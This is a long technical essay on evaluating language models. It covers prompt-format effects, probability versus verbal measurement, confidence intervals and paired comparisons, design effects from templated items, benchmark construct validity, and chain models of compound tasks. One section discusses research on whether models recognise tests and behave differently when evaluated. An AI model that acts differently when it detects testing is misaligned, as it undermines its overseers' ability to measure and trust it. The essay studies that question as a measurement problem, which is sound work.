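T0's training may also explain its poor scores on the generative tasks in the Ask Me Anything suite. T0 may have learned to give short, fixed answers, so it stopped early or gave one answer where the task required two. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Webson, Raffel and colleagues, 2021) lists 39 training datasets for T0, of which 32 mainly require a label, an option or a short answer. Only seven require longer text, either summaries (five datasets) or writing from keywords or structured data (two).

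This hypothesis fits answer generation better than question generation. Some of T0's training prompts departed from the dataset's original task, and one type asked the model to write a plausible question for a given answer. Datasets had an average of 8.03 prompts, of which 5.7 kept to the original task, so prompts that departed from it made up almost 30% of the total.

Nobody seems to have tested the hypothesis, but T5+LM, the same model before its training on these tasks, would be a good control. If it wrote better questions than T0, the training would probably be the cause of T0's failures. If it did equally badly, the cause would be something else. Checking the lengths of T0's outputs would also help, since most of its failures should be too short if the hypothesis is right.

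Format affected T0's scores on other tests. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the right ending for a text, its median accuracy rose from 33.65% to 57.93% when Webson and colleagues removed the instructions. On LAMBADA, where a model supplies the last word of a passage, T0 scored 18.7% with the plain passage and 27.8% with a fill-in-the-blank prompt. It scored 40.5% when the passages also had their normal capitals and spacing.

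### Reading probabilities or asking in words

A tester can avoid some task demands by reading the model's probabilities directly. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned how English verbs agree with their subjects should give "are" a higher probability than "is". If the tester instead quotes the phrase and asks which word is most likely to come next, the model also has to understand the question and apply what it has learned to quoted text.

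Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared asking a model questions in words with reading the probabilities it assigns to text. They tested six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families on predicting a sentence's last word, choosing a plausible word (an archer releases an arrow, not an interview) and recognizing grammatical sentences. Each test used three versions of the question. Reading probabilities generally gave better or similar results. The answers to the questions matched the probabilities less closely as the task and prompt moved further from predicting the next word. Hu and Levy concluded that failure on such questions is not conclusive evidence that a model hasn't learned a rule of language.

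Hu and Frank then asked whether task demands hurt weaker models more, as they seem to do with younger children. For grammar and word prediction, they compared asking the model a question in words with measuring the probabilities it assigns. For two kinds of reasoning, they compared having the model write the answer with the easier task of choosing between given answers. In one item, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but many people first think of $3. In the easier task, the model succeeds if it assigns the right answer a higher average log-probability per token than the intuitive one.

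In all four areas, models did worse when the test method was more demanding. The gap between the harder and easier methods was largest for models with fewer parameters or less training. A tester who uses only the harder method will therefore underestimate small models most and may overestimate how much an ability improves with size.

Guessing could produce part of this pattern in the reasoning tests. A model that knows nothing will choose the right answer from two options half the time but will almost never write it, so its raw scores will differ by about 50 points, while a model that knows everything will show no gap. The grammar test doesn't have this problem, because a guess is right half the time with either method, so it is better evidence that the demands themselves matter.

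Choosing an answer can be harder for a model than writing one. Hu and Frank cite a study by West and colleagues in which models did better at writing answers, and suggest that the wrong options in that study were unusually plausible.

Arora and colleagues found a related pattern in published GPT-3 results. Going from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters produced a much larger relative improvement on benchmarks with restricted prompts than on those with open prompts. Larger models may handle the restricted format better, but the two groups contained different benchmarks, so the difference could also come from their content.

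### Information that the output doesn't show

Even probabilities can miss information inside a model. The last part of a language model, the readout, turns its internal state into a score for every token:

score of token *v* = h · w_v

h is a list of numbers that represents the text so far, and w_v is a list that the model has learned for token *v*. The choice between "are" and "is" depends on h · (w_are − w_is). If h separates singular from plural subjects only in a direction perpendicular to w_are − w_is, the model will choose badly even though h contains the information it needs.

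He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, looked for such cases in saved copies of the Pythia models from different stages of training. They used a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal states, to tell singular from plural subjects. When Pythia-6.9B was about 0.4% of the way through training, the probe was nearly perfect, but the model's choice of verb was still at chance. Probes given only the prompt's tokens or random numbers stayed near chance, so the result doesn't come from obvious clues in the words or from the classifier alone.

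The team also trained four very small models, three of which differed only in how fast the readout learned. The gap closed later in the model with the slowest readout, so how fast the readout learns affects when the information reaches the output. Studies such as *What do Language Models Learn and When?* use simple tasks to determine when a model learns an operation, but a low score early in training may mean that the readout hasn't yet learned to output information the model already has.

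This result is much weaker grounds for explaining away a low score from a finished model, because the gap was largest early in training and the tests involved only choices between two tokens. A probe can also find information that the model never uses. When the probe was nearly perfect, no readout from another intermediate stage of training did better than chance on the same internal states. He and colleagues warn that a probe alone would overestimate what a model can express.

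### Did the model recognise the test?

A model may also score low because it recognised the test and behaved differently than it would in ordinary use. Some researchers have looked for such recognition with probes that separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. But benchmark questions also have numbered options and fixed layouts, so a probe could succeed by detecting the format.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026), an ordinary probe of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified none of the user requests as tests. After another model rewrote the requests as benchmark questions, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting them in formal academic language without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout, not tone.

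Devbunova then trained a new probe on tests and user requests in both formats. It misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and recognised all the conversational test items. This could mean that the model represents the difference between testing and use, or that the probe learned to tell two datasets apart, because the conversational items came from one dataset and the user requests from another.

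The study covers one fairly small model and only linear probes, and Devbunova doesn't claim that models are unaware of tests. It shows that anyone who blames a low score on test recognition should compare the same requests in both formats. If the score drops whenever the format changes, even for requests from real users, the format is enough to explain the low score.

### When failing in words is a real failure

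A low score still matters to the many people who can only use a model by asking it in words, even though most of these arguments make it look less serious. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a sentence is grammatical gets a written answer, and if that answer is wrong, it doesn't help them that the model assigns a higher probability to the right sentence. GPT-2's near-total failure on the Turking Test mattered to anyone who needed the model to follow long instructions.

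Comparing probabilities can also overstate a model's ability. Suppose a model gives "are" a probability of 0.02 and "is" a probability of 0.01. It passes the comparison, but it would write "are" only about once in 50 attempts. Some companies also don't let users see the probabilities. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI removed access to most of them for one model two days before a conference accepted their paper.

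The dispute is partly about which conclusion a tester wants to draw. Hu and Levy object to researchers who prompted GPT-3 or ChatGPT for judgements about sentences and drew broad conclusions about what the models understood or how well they explain human language. The same results would be good evidence against using those models as grammar checkers. Each method supports a different claim:

| Measurement | What a low score supports | What it leaves open |
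|---|---|---|
| Written answers to one prompt | The model fails with this wording and format | Whether another prompt would work |
| Written answers to varied prompts | People can't rely on the model for this operation | Whether its probabilities favour the right answers |
| Comparison of probabilities | The model doesn't favour the right text | Whether its internal states contain the information |
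| Probe of internal states | A simple classifier can't find the information | Whether the information has a more complex form |
| Score after brief training | A little practice doesn't bring out the operation | Whether more training would teach it |

A company choosing a model for customer service mainly needs the results for written answers in the format its software requires. A researcher studying what a model has learned from text also needs at least the comparison of probabilities.

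### Several prompts and a little training

Trying more prompts is the easiest way to find out how much of a low score comes from the prompt's wording. Webson and colleagues gave GPT-3 ten different prompts for RTE. One scored 58.8%, while the other nine had a median of 52.96%, about what guessing would give. A tester who tried only one of those nine might have concluded that GPT-3 couldn't do the task.

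The prompts have to differ in format, not just in their solved examples. Arora and colleagues tried three restricted prompts for CB with different examples, and GPT-J-6B averaged 23.8%. A majority vote among the three lowered the score to 17.9%, because the prompts led to many of the same mistakes. The model exceeded 80% only when the format changed.

A tester who reports the best prompt should choose it using some of the items and score it on the rest. A model that guesses on 50 yes/no items will average 50%, but the best of ten independent attempts will score about 61%. Scoring the chosen prompt on separate items gives a fair minimum estimate of what the model can do.

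If Richardson and Sabharwal are right that fast learning mostly teaches a model the format, brief training on a task can show whether the model has much ability that its low score doesn't reflect. The training has to be brief because longer training could teach the ability itself. T5+LM had a median of 51.8% on RTE, and the full-size T0, which is T5+LM with further training, reached 81.2% even though that training included no datasets for this kind of task. But the training covered 39 datasets, so it could have taught the ability instead of revealing it.

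To check for this, a tester can train a version of the model with random initial weights on the same examples. If that version improves as much, the examples are enough to teach the task, and the original model's improvement isn't evidence that it already had the ability.

Suppose a model scores 30% with an ordinary prompt, 55% with the best of several formats and 58% after training on 100 examples. The ordinary prompt clearly missed some of the model's ability, but the best prompt probably revealed most of it. If the trained model scored 95% instead and the random version stayed near chance, the low score would mostly be due to how the tester asked. If all the scores stayed near chance, the model would most likely lack the ability, although 100 examples might be too few to teach an unfamiliar format.

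## How many items does a suite need?

Each task in the Ask Me Anything suite has 50 items, so one lucky guess adds two percentage points to the score. Whether that matters depends on what the score is meant to measure. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), guidance from the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on the test items from accuracy on the wider population of similar items. If a model always picks the most probable token and gets 40 of 50 items right, its accuracy on those items is exactly 80%. Its accuracy on similar items, which is usually what people want to know, could easily be 70% or 85%.

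### Forty right out of fifty

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. For a share p̂ of right answers on *n* independent items, the textbook interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For 40 of 50, this gives 69% to 91%. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve. The formula works badly on small tests when the score is near 0% or 100%. For 48 of 50, the interval extends to 101%. For 50 of 50, it runs from 100% to 100%, which would mean that the model could never fail.

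The Wilson interval avoids both problems by calculating the margin from each possible true rate *p* instead of from the observed score. It contains every *p* for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 40 correct answers on 50 items, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 67% to 89%, and for 50 correct answers it runs from 93% to 100%. A perfect score is still compatible with a true accuracy of 94%, since a model with that accuracy would get all 50 items right about 4.5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰).

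Halving a score's margin of error takes about four times as many items. For example, a score of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 85% with 200 items and 77% to 83% with 800.

### Two models on the same items

Suppose model A scores 80% and model B scores 70% on separate sets of 50 items. The margin for the difference combines the uncertainty of both scores:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/50 + 0.7 × 0.3/50) ≈ 0.17

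The difference is 10 points with a margin of 17, so B could well be the better model.

Giving both models the same items usually makes the comparison more precise, because an item that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Only the items on which they disagree then affect the difference. If A alone is right on *b* items and B alone is right on *c*, the margin is

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

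In every row of this table, A gets 40 of 50 items right and B gets 35:

| Only A right | Only B right | Same result | Margin in points | Chance of so uneven a split between equal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7 | 31 | 17 | 36% |
| 8 | 3 | 39 | 13 | 23% |
| 6 | 1 | 43 | 10 | 13% |
| 5 | 0 | 45 | 8 | 6% |

The top row shows what to expect if the two models' mistakes are unrelated, in which case sharing items brings no benefit. The last column comes from the exact version of McNemar's test, which treats each disagreement as a coin toss. A lead of five items never reaches the usual 5% threshold, but six disagreements that all favour A would, at 3%. In the bottom row, the margin suggests a clear difference that the test doesn't quite confirm, because the margin formula understates the uncertainty when there are so few disagreements.

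*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) measured the benefit of testing both models on the same items in 40 comparisons between open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Using the pairing in the analysis reduced the number of items needed by a factor of 2.15 in the median comparison. Kotawala presents this reduction as an improvement on a formula from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), but Miller also derived that formula for paired comparisons. The reduction therefore measures the benefit of using the pairing instead of ignoring it, and does not show that Miller's advice was wrong.

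The same reasoning gives the number of items to plan for. To detect a true difference δ in 80% of tests, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, a tester needs about

n = 7.85 × (d − δ²)/δ²

where *d* is the share of items on which the models disagree. For a difference of 10 points, that means about 290 items if they disagree on 38% of them, as in the top row of the table, but only about 102 if they disagree on 14%, as in the third row. Detecting 3 points takes far more. Miller's example needs 969 questions, and that assumes scores without any randomness in the answers.

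If a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, asking each question several times also helps. In another of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. On the same assumptions, the smallest detectable difference on a 50-item test would fall from about 26 points to 15. Repeated answers can't compensate for an unrepresentative choice of questions, so the benefit levels off.

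Comparing many models also raises the risk of false positives. Ten models make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would differ at the 5% level by chance. Kotawala calculates that a standard correction for 45 comparisons requires about 2.14 times as many items as a single comparison. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired method to larger groups of models.

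### More templates or more fillings?

All these formulas assume that items are independent, but items from the same template are not. A model that misreads the template's wording may fail on every one of them, so results after the first few add little information.

Suppose each template has *m* items and the results on any two of them have a correlation of ρ. Each item then partly repeats the information in *m* − 1 others, which multiplies the variance of the average score by the design effect:

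design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative. With ρ = 0.1, 300 items from three templates have a design effect of 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so they carry the information of about 28 independent items. Other ways of building the test compare as follows:

| Templates | Items per template | Total items | Equivalent independent items |
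|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 28 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 158 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 |

Using ten times as many templates while keeping the test the same length adds the equivalent of 130 items, compared with two for using ten times as many fillings. Three templates can never provide the equivalent of more than 3/ρ, or 30, items, however many fillings they have.

The template alone may have determined whether Multi-LMentry's scorer accepted Qwen2.5-14B's answers on the German bigger-number task. If so, ρ, the correlation between results on items from the same template, was 1, and the 3,000 items from three templates gave only as much information as three independent items.

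The correlation can be high even when a scorer works properly. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, which creates many versions of each school word problem from a template. The correlation within templates was about 0.74. At that level, 300 items from three templates would be worth about four independent ones. Qiu repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems and measured how much the scores varied:

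| Templates | Problems per template | Standard deviation of the score | Share of ordinary 95% intervals containing the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 | 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 | 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

With ten templates, the ordinary interval did not contain the true score about half the time. These figures come from one model with 1.5 billion parameters, and ρ varies between models and tests. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, the median correlation within a code repository was only 0.034.

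Even a small correlation matters when the groups are large. Kotawala treated the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro as groups of about 859 questions each. For one pair of models 6.6 points apart, the differences in their scores had a correlation of 0.036 within subjects. That gave a design effect of 31.5 and raised the number of questions needed from 432 to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains.

With enough groups, a tester can estimate the effect of grouping from the results. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlations within each group. On DROP, where many questions share a passage, these were about three times as large as ordinary standard errors. With few groups, however, the data contain too little information about how groups differ. Qiu found that 95% intervals produced by resampling whole templates contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates.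 For tasks from two code repositories, the intervals contained it 53% of the time.

Qiu instead takes ρ from earlier results, or from a pilot with at least 15 templates, and multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This raised the share of intervals containing the true score to 93–98% on the GSM-Symbolic tests with two or more problems per template.

The hand-written items in the Ask Me Anything suite are less repetitive than template fillings, but each task may use a single instruction, such as "Rewrite the statement as a yes/no question". If so, the interval of 67% to 89% applies only to new statements with that instruction, not to other wordings of the instruction.

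### Averages of partial scores

The Wilson interval also assumes that every item scores 0 or 1. Five of the eight Ask Me Anything tasks use ROUGE or token F1, which give partial credit, so the same average can come from very different sets of scores. For example, 50 outputs average 80% if they all score 0.8, with no variation, or if 40 score 1 and ten score 0, which is the most variation possible for that average. A binomial interval such as Wilson's is calculated from the average and the number of items, and it assumes the maximum variation in both cases, which usually makes it too wide for partial-credit scores. Miller points out that the developers of Llama 3 mistakenly used a binomial interval for F1 scores.

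A bootstrap estimates the interval by resampling the scores themselves. The tester draws 50 scores at random from the 50 results, allowing repeats, and records their average. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. If 30 outputs score 1 and 20 score 0.5, the bootstrap interval is about 73% to 87%, whereas the Wilson formula would give 67% to 89%.

If items come in groups, the tester should draw whole groups, as the Python model-comparison library *evalci* (2026) does. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) tested research ideas using sets of six comparisons that shared the same background literature. Drawing whole sets widened the intervals by 11% to 27%.

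Other methods may suit 50 items better than the bootstrap. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, since the standard deviation of the item scores divided by √n gives a suitable standard error. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated tests with fewer than 100 items and found that most bootstrap intervals were too narrow. For continuous scores between 0 and 1, Arawjo recommends a logit-t interval, which is calculated on a log-odds scale and so stays within that range. A bootstrap interval still suits ROUGE better than a binomial interval does, but with 50 items it is probably somewhat too narrow.

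### Where the guidance differs

Miller wrote mainly for large benchmarks and recommended the central limit theorem for calculating error bars. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, objected that many newer tests have only tens or hundreds of items. In their simulations with 100 items, the textbook 95% interval captured the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The main recommendations are:

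| Question | Miller | Bowyer and colleagues | Arawjo, for 15 to 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, right or wrong answers | Textbook formula | Wilson or Bayesian interval | Wilson interval |
| Two models, same items | Paired standard error | Paired Bayesian interval | Bonett–Price interval |
| Bootstrap for a simple average | Unnecessary | Too narrow on small tests | Avoid |

For a single score, the disagreement matters little unless the score is near 0% or 100%. With 40 correct answers out of 50, the textbook and Wilson limits differ by about two percentage points. There is no good reason to avoid the Wilson interval.

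Which method to use for pairs is harder to settle. The Bayesian method estimates how strongly the two models' results are correlated, while the Bonett–Price method adds one imaginary disagreement in favour of each model before calculating the margin. Arawjo found that Bonett–Price was more reliable in the worst cases and produced fewer false alarms, and that the Bayesian method got worse above about 125 items. For the third row of the first table, where six disagreements favour A and one favours B, Bonett–Price gives an interval from about −1 to 21 points. This includes zero, so the difference is uncertain, as the exact test also showed.

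Kotawala recommends a paired bootstrap for partial scores, which seems to contradict Arawjo. However, Kotawala's false-alarm simulations used 500 items, so both could be right about the sizes they tested. For grouped items, Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors also failed on small tests, and they preferred a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group. NIST suggests a related approach, a mixed model that estimates each question's difficulty and each language model's ability. It can give narrower intervals, but only by making more assumptions about the data.

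None of these intervals corrects for a biased scorer. If a model judge scores one model's style too highly, adding items makes the wrong difference look more certain. Arawjo recommends having people label a random sample of the outputs and using the judge's errors on that sample to correct both the score and its interval. The accompanying software requires at least 15 human labels and 50 judged items.

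### When 50 items are enough

Fifty items can reveal large differences. If one model gets 45 right and another gets 25 right on a separate set of 50, the gap is 40 points, with a margin of error of about 16 points. If two models answer the same 50 items and disagree on a fifth of them, the true difference must be about 16 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Smaller gaps between the model groups in the Ask Me Anything study could easily be due to the choice of items, especially for answer generation, which has only one task. Averaging several models in a group reduces the effect of their individual mistakes, but not the effect of item choice, because they all answered the same 50 items.

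A small test is also enough to detect total failure. If a model gets none of 50 items right, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 7%, so almost certainly either the model can't do the task in that format or the scorer is broken. Even ten items are usually enough, since a model with a true accuracy of 50% would fail all ten only once in 1,024 tests.

A suite needs more items to detect rare faults. If a fault affects one item in ten, a test of 50 independent items has a 99.5% chance of including at least one example of it. If the fault affects one item in a hundred, the chance is only 39%, and the tester would need 299 items to raise it to 95%.

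## Do the scores measure separate abilities, and do they predict success on larger tasks?

Adding items makes each score more precise, but eight precise scores may all measure the same ability. Separate scores for question generation, answer selection, answer generation and extraction help with diagnosis only if a model can be good at one task and bad at another. Anyone who uses the scores to choose a model also assumes that they predict its performance on larger tasks.

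### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists check whether tests measure separate abilities by comparing how strongly their scores correlate. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applies two standards from psychology to AI benchmarks. A test has convergent validity if it ranks test-takers in much the same order as other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if it agrees less with tests of different abilities.

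Scores on two tests can also correlate because the tests use the same method. Someone who is good at ruling out implausible options will do well on multiple-choice tests of both history and chemistry. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske therefore proposed a crossed design, in which the researcher tests every ability with every method and compares the correlations between the scores.

A simple calculation shows what crossing adds. Suppose a model's score is the sum of four unrelated parts: its general strength, its ability at the operation, its skill with the method, and noise. Let *g*, *a* and *m* be the shares of the variance between models that come from the first three. The expected correlations are then:

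| Pair of tests | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| Same operation, different methods | g + a |
| Different operations, same method | g + m |
| Different operations, different methods | g |

If the three correlations are 0.75, 0.80 and 0.60, then *a* is 0.15 and *m* is 0.20, so the method matters more than the operation.

This calculation is impossible for the Ask Me Anything suite because each operation has its own scoring rule. The two extraction tasks share an operation and a scorer, so their expected correlation is *g* + *a* + *m*. Extraction and question generation share neither, so their expected correlation is *g*. The difference is *a* + *m*, and *a* and *m* can't be estimated separately from these data.

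Gaps between average scores have the same problem. A model might score 95% on selection and 60% on question generation because it selects better than it writes, or because the selection rule accepts any listed option while ROUGE penalizes good paraphrases. The fairest comparison is between extraction and question generation, since token F1 and ROUGE-1 use the same formula. But even these two scores aren't on the same scale, because copying the input unchanged scores more than twice as high on the published question-generation items as on the published news story.

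### A crossed version of the suite

A crossed suite would test each operation with several methods, all of which score correctness and not just valid form:

| Operation | Written answer, exact match | Written answer, model judge | Choice from four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question generation | Turn a generated statement into its one yes/no question | Write a question about a marked word | Pick the question that matches the statement |
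| Answer selection | Write only the name of the right category | Name the right category in a sentence | Give the letter of the right category |
| Extraction | Copy only the birthname | Give the birthname in a sentence | Pick the birthname from four names in the biography |

Answer generation does not fit the first column because a sentence has many good endings. In the last column, picking a question from four is partly a selection task, so changing the method also changes the operation being tested. A builder who dropped that column could still compare the two kinds of written answer.

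Scores on small tests also correlate less strongly than the abilities they measure. Suppose the models' true accuracies on a task average 80%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 50 items per test, the random choice of items produces error with a standard deviation of between five and six points. Two tests of the same ability would then correlate at only about 0.77.

Correlations measured on only a few models are also imprecise. With ten unrelated models, a measured correlation of 0.7 has a 95% interval from about 0.13 to 0.92, which is too wide to distinguish between any of the patterns above. With 53 models, the interval narrows to about 0.53 to 0.82.

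### Fifty-three models on 56 benchmarks

Desai and colleagues ran instruction-tuned models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks. They gave each benchmark one of 11 labels based on what its developers set out to measure. Four labels covered capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization), and seven covered safety topics such as refusal and bias. They then compared the model rankings from every pair of benchmarks.

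They first dropped eight benchmarks. Four of these hardly separated the best models from the average ones. The other four ranked three models differently from an earlier study, and a check of the outputs suggested that these benchmarks were measuring how well models followed an answer format. In bAbI, one of these four, the prompt required a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 sampled items asked for a two-step route, such as "west north". On those items, 47 of the models scored zero.

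The main results for the remaining 48 benchmarks are differences between average rank correlations, except in the last row, which is a correlation:

| Comparison | All 53 models | Released before October 2024 | Released later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same capability label minus different capability labels | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Same capability label minus same safety label | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Same bias benchmark minus same target group | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
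| Refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones | −0.42 | −0.51 | −0.30 |

The top row matters most for a diagnostic suite. Two reasoning benchmarks agreed no more closely than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark did. Safety benchmarks with the same label often disagreed, which may mean that a label like "bias" covers several different things.

The top row leaves out summarization, the only capability that was distinct from the others. But both summarization benchmarks use a version of ROUGE and no other benchmark in the set does, so the scorer could explain the difference, as in the Ask Me Anything suite.

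For each pair of benchmarks, the team also estimated either one ability per model or two, and used the estimates to predict held-back answers to single items. They measured the predictions by AUC, the chance that a right answer receives a higher predicted probability than a wrong one. Estimating reasoning and knowledge separately raised AUC by only 0.011, less than the 0.016 gained by estimating separate abilities for two reasoning benchmarks. The gain was 0.062 for refusal and over-refusal, which are close to opposites.

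### Was it the format?

Desai and colleagues tested whether a shared format or a shared label better predicted agreement between benchmarks on reasoning, comprehension and refusal. With three formats (multiple choice, free answers scored by exact match, and free answers scored by a model judge), the regression coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared label. When they grouped the formats into just two, model-judged and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for label fell to −0.058.

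These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the attempt to separate format from label depends heavily on one benchmark. According to the team's list, every judged benchmark in this comparison measures refusal, and only one refusal benchmark uses another format, multiple choice. Its rankings did resemble those of other multiple-choice benchmarks.

The result for bias is harder to dismiss. Several of the bias benchmarks report separate scores for gender and race. If these scores measured gender bias and racial bias, the gender scores from two benchmarks should agree more than the gender and race scores from one benchmark. Instead, the scores from one benchmark agreed more, by 0.72 on average. The benchmark's design therefore affected the scores far more than whether they covered gender or race.

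An item can also require a different ability from the one on its label. In one item from BBQ, a bias benchmark, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. The rankings from BBQ's accuracy score agreed more with those from reasoning benchmarks than with those from other bias benchmarks, by 0.15.

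These results don't prove that reasoning and knowledge are one ability. The open models ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and variation in their general strength can raise every correlation and hide real differences between abilities. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove this effect.

### How much is just model size?

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tried to separate model size from ability. The study used a public leaderboard's scores for 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a varied collection that includes counting objects, detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. All 19 tasks were multiple choice, and the scorer took the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, so differences in format could not lower the correlations between tasks.

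The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Two tasks that involve looking up details in a list, one about penguins and one about coloured objects, had a correlation of 0.93. The lowest correlation, 0.11, was between judging statements about sports and working out who is lying. After Kearns subtracted the accuracy that each model's size would predict, the average fell to 0.48, so size accounted for only part of the agreement.

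Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain many correlations at once. On the raw scores, it found one dominant factor with 72% of the variance that the factors explained. Kearns regards this factor as largely a stand-in for model size and proposes a model that includes size directly. That model also replaces each accuracy *B* with a quantity based on

log[(B − c) / (1 − B)]

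where *c* is the accuracy expected from guessing. This stretches the scale near the top. With four options, a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than two and a half times as much as a rise from 50% to 55%.

The new model had three sizeable factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variance. The first was strongest on simple counting and parsing, the second on tasks such as sarcasm, and the third on keeping track of changes over several steps. But a version with the stretched scale and no information about size gave almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%, so the change of scale, rather than the inclusion of size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. The number of abilities a suite appears to measure can therefore depend on how the analyst scales the scores.

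Kearns also tested whether the factors could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. For the highest-scoring fifth of models, the average squared error was 1.16, compared with 3.56 when predicting from model size alone, and the factors did better than size on all 19 tasks. An earlier method based on the other tasks' scores had an error of 1.47. The improvement over that method was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task. Scores on small tasks can thus provide useful information about another task that model size does not, at least when all the tasks share a format.

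Most benchmark articles don't report the comparisons needed to answer these questions. Of the 445 articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 35.2% compared the new benchmark with others for similar phenomena, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Yet 61.2% described what they measured as a combination of several abilities. The reviewers advise builders to measure each ability separately, which helps only if the resulting scores differ. Only 31.2% of the articles compared results with a more realistic setting, which is the most important evidence for predicting success on larger tasks.

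### The chain model

The simplest way to predict a larger task from its parts is to treat it as a chain. If every step must succeed and the steps fail independently, the chance of success is the product of the steps' accuracies:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Three steps at 90% give 0.9³, or about 73%. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) proposes the same idea as a general law for reasoning models, in the form

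accuracy = exp(−λκ)

where κ is the number of basic steps a question needs and λ reflects the model's error rate. An accuracy of 90% per step corresponds to a λ of about 0.105.

The formula needs the probability that each step is right. The Ask Me Anything scores don't measure this, because some check only the form of an answer and the others give partial credit. Multiplying them therefore wouldn't predict how often a chain succeeds, even if every link between the suite's scores and the prompting method's gain were sound.

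The formula also assumes that steps fail independently, which isn't true of real chains. If the same hard inputs cause every step to fail, a model that gets each of three steps right 90% of the time could complete the chain 90% of the time. If the failures never fall on the same input, it would succeed 70% of the time. The formula's estimate of 73% is close to the bottom of this range, so shared difficulty usually makes long chains succeed more often than the formula predicts. This may partly explain why models did far better on Panda and colleagues' longest arithmetic procedures than they would have if their errors were independent.

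A later step can also rescue an earlier mistake or stumble over a correct result. For a chain of two steps, the chance of success is

P = p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀

where *p* is the accuracy of the first step, s₁ is the accuracy of the second step after a good result and s₀ its accuracy after a bad one. Suppose a model writes a good question 90% of the time and answers good questions correctly 90% of the time. If a bad question always leads to a wrong answer, the model succeeds 81% of the time. If the answer is "yes" or "no", a bad question may still lead to the right answer half the time, which raises the figure to 86%.

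Suppose the 90% for answering came from short, clear questions written by a person. The model's own questions may be correct but long or oddly phrased, and its accuracy on those might be only 70%. With no lucky answers, the chain would then succeed 63% of the time, even though each step scored 90% on its own test. A suite can detect this problem by testing the second step on outputs from the first as well as on clean inputs.

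### When both parts work and the combination fails

*AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 260 everyday problems that each need one commonsense choice and one piece of arithmetic, with 180 kept for testing. In one, a garage contains a power drill, six hammers, three extension cords, a leaf blower and seven screwdrivers. The electrical items belong in a weatherproof cabinet, and the task is to work out how many items go in it (five).

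The team also split each problem into a commonsense question and an arithmetic question. For the commonsense question, models had to identify which items belong in the cabinet, without being given any numbers. For the arithmetic question, they were given the drill, cords and blower and had to work out how many items that makes. The 61 models had a median accuracy above 85% on each step and got both steps right separately on nearly 75% of problems, but their median accuracy on the combined problems was 42%.

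The results for individual models allow a check of the chain model. The "Product" column multiplies the accuracies of the two steps:

| Test-taker | Common sense | Arithmetic | Product | Both steps right separately | Combined problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.9% | 96.1% | 90.2% | 90.0% | 73.3% |
| SimpleRL 32B | 95.6% | 97.8% | 93.5% | 93.9% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.3% | 94.4% | 88.1% | 88.9% | 60.6% |
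| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 90.6% | 80.6% | 73.0% | 72.2% | 34.4% |
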